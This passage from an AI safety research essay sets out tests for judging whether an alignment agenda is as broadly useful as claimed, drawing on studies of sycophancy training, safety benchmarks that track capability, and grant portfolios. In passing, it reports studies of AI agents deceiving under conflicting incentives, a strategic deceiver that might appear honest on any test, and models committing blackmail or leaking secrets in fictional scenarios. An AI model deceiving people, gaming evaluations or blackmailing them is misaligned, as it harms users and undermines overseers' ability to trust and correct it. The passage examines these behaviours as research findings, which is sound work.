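The evidence is weakest for the claim that the same remedy works on both mild and serious forms. Denison's retraining experiment is the closest test, and it suggests that training a model out of mild cheating somewhat reduces a more serious kind. But the model had learned both kinds in the same series of tasks, which may have linked them more closely than ordinary training would.

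Pandey's study suggests that a treatment can change sycophantic behaviour without changing much inside the model. Training two models against sycophancy reduced it by 93% in one and 46% in the other, but probes still found the shared signal for falsehood as easily as before. The models should keep recognising false claims, so this isn't necessarily a failure. The training probably changed what the models did with that signal when a user was wrong. The study didn't test whether they would also use it differently when they had an incentive to deceive.

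Steering has a similar limit. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) finds that a direction meant to represent sycophancy mostly represented agreement in general. Steering against it also made the model less willing to agree with true claims, so a drop in sycophancy from this kind of steering doesn't mean the model has become more honest.

Even treatments aimed directly at deception have had modest results. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares several ways of training AI agents that had a reason to deceive. Only one clearly changed how often they deceived, reducing the rate by 11 percentage points to 40%. Another method, training on conversations graded for deception, raised the success rate of the agents' lies from 41% to about 76%, even when the grading was meant to reward honesty.

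A direct test would train one copy of a model against sycophancy and another on something unrelated, then compare how often each deceives people in pursuit of a goal. Smith and his co-authors raise a difficulty that would remain even if the first copy deceived people less often. Developers can reduce sycophancy with ordinary training because they can measure it from what the model says, but a strategic deceiver that understood its situation might try to look honest on any test they used.

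## How to test a claim of broad relevance

Funders and researchers have to choose between agendas long before anyone can run a decisive experiment on a scheming model. Until then, they can apply five tests to the claim that an agenda helps with nearly every failure. An agenda that fails one of them may still be worth pursuing, but its supporters haven't yet given a reason to believe it is as broad as they say.

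### Fill in every step for one failure

A supporter picks the failure that the agenda is best suited to address and writes out all five parts of a full claim, from the result to the conditions. If nobody can do this for that failure, the claim that the agenda helps with the others is a guess.

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a 15-question worksheet for this purpose and filled it in for five papers as examples. Researchers describe their work's direct and indirect effects and tick any warning signs that apply. One sign is that the results rest on strong theoretical assumptions or come only from weak models, because plausible ideas are abundant in deep learning and an untested one is worth relatively little. Another is that the method makes a system much less useful, because a company under pressure will probably drop it. Researchers also have to describe a way their own work could speed up dangerous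 AI.

The worksheet has no questions about which failures the work would not address or whether a simpler method would be enough. Researchers also fill it in for their own projects, and Ngo's history suggests that clever people can do that convincingly for almost any project.

A supporter can reply that by the time every step is clear, it will be too late to influence the design. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. This is a good reason to accept rough steps but a weaker reason to accept a missing one, because somebody has to make those early decisions and the supporter should be able to say who.

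### Name a failure it won't help with

Research that helps in a specific way usually has an obvious limit on which problems it helps with. Hendrycks and Mazeika list research that might reduce each of eight dangers, from AI weapons to the gradual loss of human skills. They include anomaly detection under four. They mention transparency tools, which include interpretability, under only one, although they give transparency their highest rating for importance.

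The supporter should then replace the argument's subject with another to check whether it would justify unrelated research too. "Understanding neural networks will help in ways nobody can foresee" is just as plausible when said of understanding how bees navigate. Adding that neural networks are the systems people worry about rules out the bees, but the argument still supports every study of neural networks, including those mainly useful for making them more capable.

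Some proposals do help with nearly every AI safety problem. Slowing down AI development, for example, would give people more time to deal with almost any failure, and the mechanism is easy to state. But its supporters can still name something it wouldn't prevent, such as misuse of models that people have already downloaded.

### Compare it with the simplest method

*Impact stories for model internals* came from a workshop exercise in which the organiser asked participants to consider whether each use really needed a model's internals. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a model could manipulate people could search its internal activity for signs of social reasoning. The auditor could also train a copy to be manipulative and measure how well it does, which requires no understanding of the network.

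A proponent can reply that studying a model's internals offers something the simple method doesn't. A model may be less able to hide facts from someone who can see more of its computation, an inspector may notice a problem nobody thought to test for, and the two methods may fail in unrelated ways. These are good replies, but each applies only to some uses. The participants also had very different uses in mind, so "interpretability beats the alternatives" would be a different claim for each of them. Their favourites included auditing, unlearning and flagging answers the model produced by an unusual process, even if nobody understands that process.

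Comparison with a simple method can also expose a bad measure. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of AI agents at work and label each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (how often an "unsafe" label is right) with recall (how many of the unsafe records the model catches). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

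F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones.

### Check that the score doesn't just rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al.) measured how many safety benchmarks would let a company pass off a more capable model as a safer one.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 ordinary tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the results so that the average on every test was 0 and the spread was the same. A model's capability score is then a weighted sum of its 12 rescaled results:

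capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's result on one test, and each w is that test's weight. The weights are chosen to make the weighted sum vary as much as possible across models, and statisticians call this sum the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

Ren's team then compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the rank correlation is

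ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

| Property | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people oversee stronger AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Lack of social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
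| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not being sycophantic | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Ren's team treated correlations below 0.4 as low. Ordinary ability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the benchmarks at the top of the table look much like additional ability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study had high correlations.

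Researchers often use TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, in experiments on deception. But a model can improve its score just by knowing more, so the score is hard to use as evidence for claims about deception. With sycophancy, by contrast, more capable models flattered users more, so a company could not have presented a bigger model as progress.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the property. Calibration means being right as often as one's stated confidence implies. Suppose one model is 60% sure of every answer and gets 60% right, while another is 100% sure and gets 90% right. The first is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, where lower is better, adds the squared error in confidence to a penalty for uncertain answers:

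first model: (0.6 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

second model: (0.9 − 1)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10

The worse-calibrated model gets the better Brier score because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based only on the score's first term had a correlation of 0.20.

Readers raised objections under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's post summarising the study. One pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so a high correlation may reflect that trend and be weak evidence about the benchmark. If developers start removing knowledge of weapons from their best models, the correlation for WMDP will become less negative and could turn positive. Somebody could also make a benchmark look good by choosing which models to include. A member of the team agreed that the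 correlations don't show causation and may not last, but defended them as a starting point for working out which problems will persist as models grow. The post predicts that sycophancy may start to improve with capability, as truthfulness did.

Another reader thought the steepness of the trend mattered more than the correlation, because if scores rise reliably with capability but only from 70 to 71, nobody can advertise much progress. The team member mostly accepted this too.

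A high correlation between benchmark scores and capability is ambiguous. Either the property improves with capability, and safety researchers can leave it to others, or the benchmark misses the situations where it doesn't. A low correlation also proves little, because a benchmark that scored models at random would have one.

A proponent can best reply by keeping the model fixed. If a method makes one model more truthful without making it better at anything else, it doesn't matter that larger models are also more truthful. For this reason, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend reporting both the change in safety and the change in general capability. Ren's team agrees in principle but warns that others ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, part of the bias benchmark BBQ serves as a control. It mostly tests reading comprehension, and its scores have a correlation of 0.77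 with capability, but Google DeepMind reported higher scores on that part as a safety result.

### Later studies of safety benchmarks

Later work supports the general finding that safety doesn't simply come with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to misuse dangerous abilities, finds a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of chatbots. The MASK results also support this finding, since models trained with more computing power knew more but lied more.

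But a benchmark that passes this test may still not measure what its name suggests. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the data from *Safetywashing* to compare nine measures that had low correlations with capability. Apart from the three kinds of jailbreak, many of these measures were barely correlated with one another, so the nine don't all measure a single quantity called safety.

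Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether each benchmark's label matches what it measures. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models similarly, and more similarly than a bias benchmark and a reasoning benchmark do. Safety benchmarks with the same label often failed this check. BBQ's accuracy score, often the only measure of bias that companies report for new models, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ-style question, Maria and John both go to the gym and the model is asked who is strong. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly and overlooks the option "not answerable".

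Bias and safety may each consist of several unrelated things, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. They also found that using an AI judge to grade answers made two benchmarks more alike than sharing a label did. Researchers could test a sycophancy benchmark with "deception" in its title the same way, by checking whether it ranks models more like other deception benchmarks or more like tests of something else.

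Reliable correlations need many models. Wang and colleagues measured how often models correctly judge a harmless R-Judge record to be safe. This rate had a correlation of 0.85 with a standard knowledge test across their first nine models, but 0.16 across 20. Two other R-Judge scores still had correlations above 0.7 with the same test, so a supporter who reports one reassuring figure should also say which score it comes from and how many models were tested.

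### Predict a result and say what would end the project

Supporters can explain almost any result once they have seen it, so predictions made in advance are a better test. In a study of 21 models, more capable systems had been more likely to commit blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behaviour. Before adding more models, Wang and colleagues predicted that the correlation would move to between −0.20 and +0.25, and that its margin of error would exclude −0.44. The new correlation was −0.16, which is within the predicted range, but the margin of error still included −0.44, so the second prediction was wrong.

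They had also set a threshold for the correlation between R-Judge and behaviour in those scenarios. When the correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.23, below the threshold, they stopped collecting R-Judge data. They admit that nobody independently dated their notes. An easy fix is to send a copy to someone else.

Proponents of basic science can predict results that would show whether they are on the right track, even though nobody can predict a discovery. In the example of the robot and the red cup, singular learning theory implied that the robot would switch from the window to the cup after about 20,000 examples. If a real robot switched after 500, or never, that would be evidence against the theory, whether or not the theory ever made an AI system safer. Where proponents can't make such a prediction, they can state what they expect to understand by a certain date and agree to let somebody outside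 the project judge whether they succeeded.

### What breadth is worth

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the breadth of a claim. A broad agenda has a 50% chance of maturing in time. If it does, it has a 30% chance of applying to real systems, and if it applies, it has a 20% chance of averting any given failure:

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03

If it is relevant to ten failures, it averts 0.30 of them on average. A narrow agenda aims at one failure, with better odds at each step:

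0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.168

The broad agenda looks nearly twice as good if it helps with all ten failures, but it must help with at least six to come out ahead, since 0.168 / 0.03 = 5.6. A supporter who can fill in the steps for two failures and has only a feeling about the other eight has not yet shown that the broad agenda is better.

All ten failures also depend on the same first two steps, and there is only a 15% chance that both steps hold. The broad agenda therefore has at least an 85% chance of helping with nothing, and the possibility that the last step fails for all ten raises this to 87%. The narrow agenda has an 83% chance of helping with nothing, so the difference in risk is small for a single project.

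Most people would disagree about the 30% chance that the broad agenda applies to real systems. If it were 60%, the agenda would need to address only three failures to come out ahead. Dewey's estimate in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* depended on the same step. The calculation also weights all failures equally, so it undervalues a narrow agenda aimed at the worst one.

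### Three agendas put to the tests

| Test | Logical uncertainty | SAEs | A sycophancy benchmark labelled "deception" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step for one failure | Fails: nobody has said what developers would do differently | Passes for giving auditors leads to check; fails for certifying that a model is honest | Passes for sycophancy; the step to strategic deception is missing |
| A failure it won't help with | Passes if supporters concede misuse, for example | Passes: an SAE won't stop a developer who wants a harmful model | Passes: it would miss a model that never flatters but hides sabotage |
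| Simplest method | No comparison yet; AlphaGo manages without the theory | Mostly fails against probes and prompts, less so for discovery | A chatbot that always disagrees would get a perfect score if the test counts only agreement |
| Capability | Doesn't apply, because there is no safety score | Passes if researchers keep both the model and the investigator fixed | Passes on the 2024 figures |
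| Prediction and stopping point | Fails: no practical result by any date | Passes once: DeepMind's team predicted a benefit, didn't find it and gave SAEs a lower priority | Untested: training against sycophancy should reduce strategic deception |

Logical uncertainty does worst, mainly because of the first test. MIRI argued in its technical agenda that developers will need to know how to design agents that behave as intended even in situations the programmers didn't foresee. That need covers many failures, but the argument doesn't show which design choice a theory of logical uncertainty would change.

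SAEs look better or worse depending on the task, which is a good reason to make claims about specific tasks. The sycophancy benchmark easily passes the capability test but is still mislabelled, so that test alone would not catch the problem. The benchmark would pass most of the tests if its supporters changed its title.

### What the tests would have rejected

Training on human feedback (RLHF) is the hardest case for the capability test. Christiano worked on it from 2017 to 2020 as alignment research. In an early experiment, he and his colleagues used about 900 human judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write down. The path was clear, and the method did something simpler methods did not. But it also made models more useful, and scores on the benchmarks closest to its aim, which measure whether people like a model's answers, rise with capability.

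People still dispute whether rejecting RLHF would have been a mistake. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano stands by his reasons for doing the work but rejects any vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. A commenter on the post attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. Another participant doubted that ChatGPT had depended on safety researchers, arguing that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. If so, rejecting the research would have made little difference to either the harms or the benefits. A funder in 2017 could not have known any of this, but the capability test would at least have led them to consider these questions.

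Researchers who do conceptual work have a clearer reason to object to these tests. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* is scornful of abstract arguments about deep learning, but it grants that early conceptual work produced the useful notion of corrigibility, which is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Those researchers could have named the failure and the user from the start, but it would have been unreasonable to expect them to compare methods or measure anything when no system worth testing existed.

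Faraday's work on electricity would have failed the first test, along with Thomson's vortex atoms. Nobody has a good list of the research that led nowhere, so we can't say how often a funder who applied the tests strictly would turn down a good project.

### Holding several agendas at once

A funder doesn't have to apply them strictly to every grant. Suppose there are ten failures and money for ten grants of equal size. Each narrow grant goes to a different failure and succeeds or fails independently of the others. Each broad grant is relevant to all ten failures, but all the broad grants depend on the same first two steps. With the odds used above:

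| Grants | Failures averted on average | Chance of averting none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 narrow | 1.68 | 16% |
| 9 narrow, 1 broad | 1.77 | 17% |
| 7 narrow, 3 broad | 1.82 | 23% |
| 10 broad | 1.34 | 85% |

One broad grant improves the average at almost no extra risk. Two more add little because they mostly succeed in the same cases as the first, and making ten broad grants is much worse than making none.

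The case for the single broad grant depends on it being as broad as its supporters say. If it is relevant to only three of the ten failures, the average falls to about 1.59, and another narrow grant would have been better. The second test is therefore worth running even for a funder who can tolerate being wrong, since it is the quickest way to find out how many failures supporters have in mind.

Funders should also check which assumptions their broad grants share. Three interpretability projects may list different failures but all depend on people being able to divide a network into parts they understand. Replacing one of them with work on singular learning theory or agent foundations would spread the risk better, even if the replacement looked slightly less promising by itself. Spreading risk is a reason to give a small grant to an agenda that fails the first test, but not to move most of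 a field into it. Dewey similarly wanted some HRAD work to continue despite his doubts.
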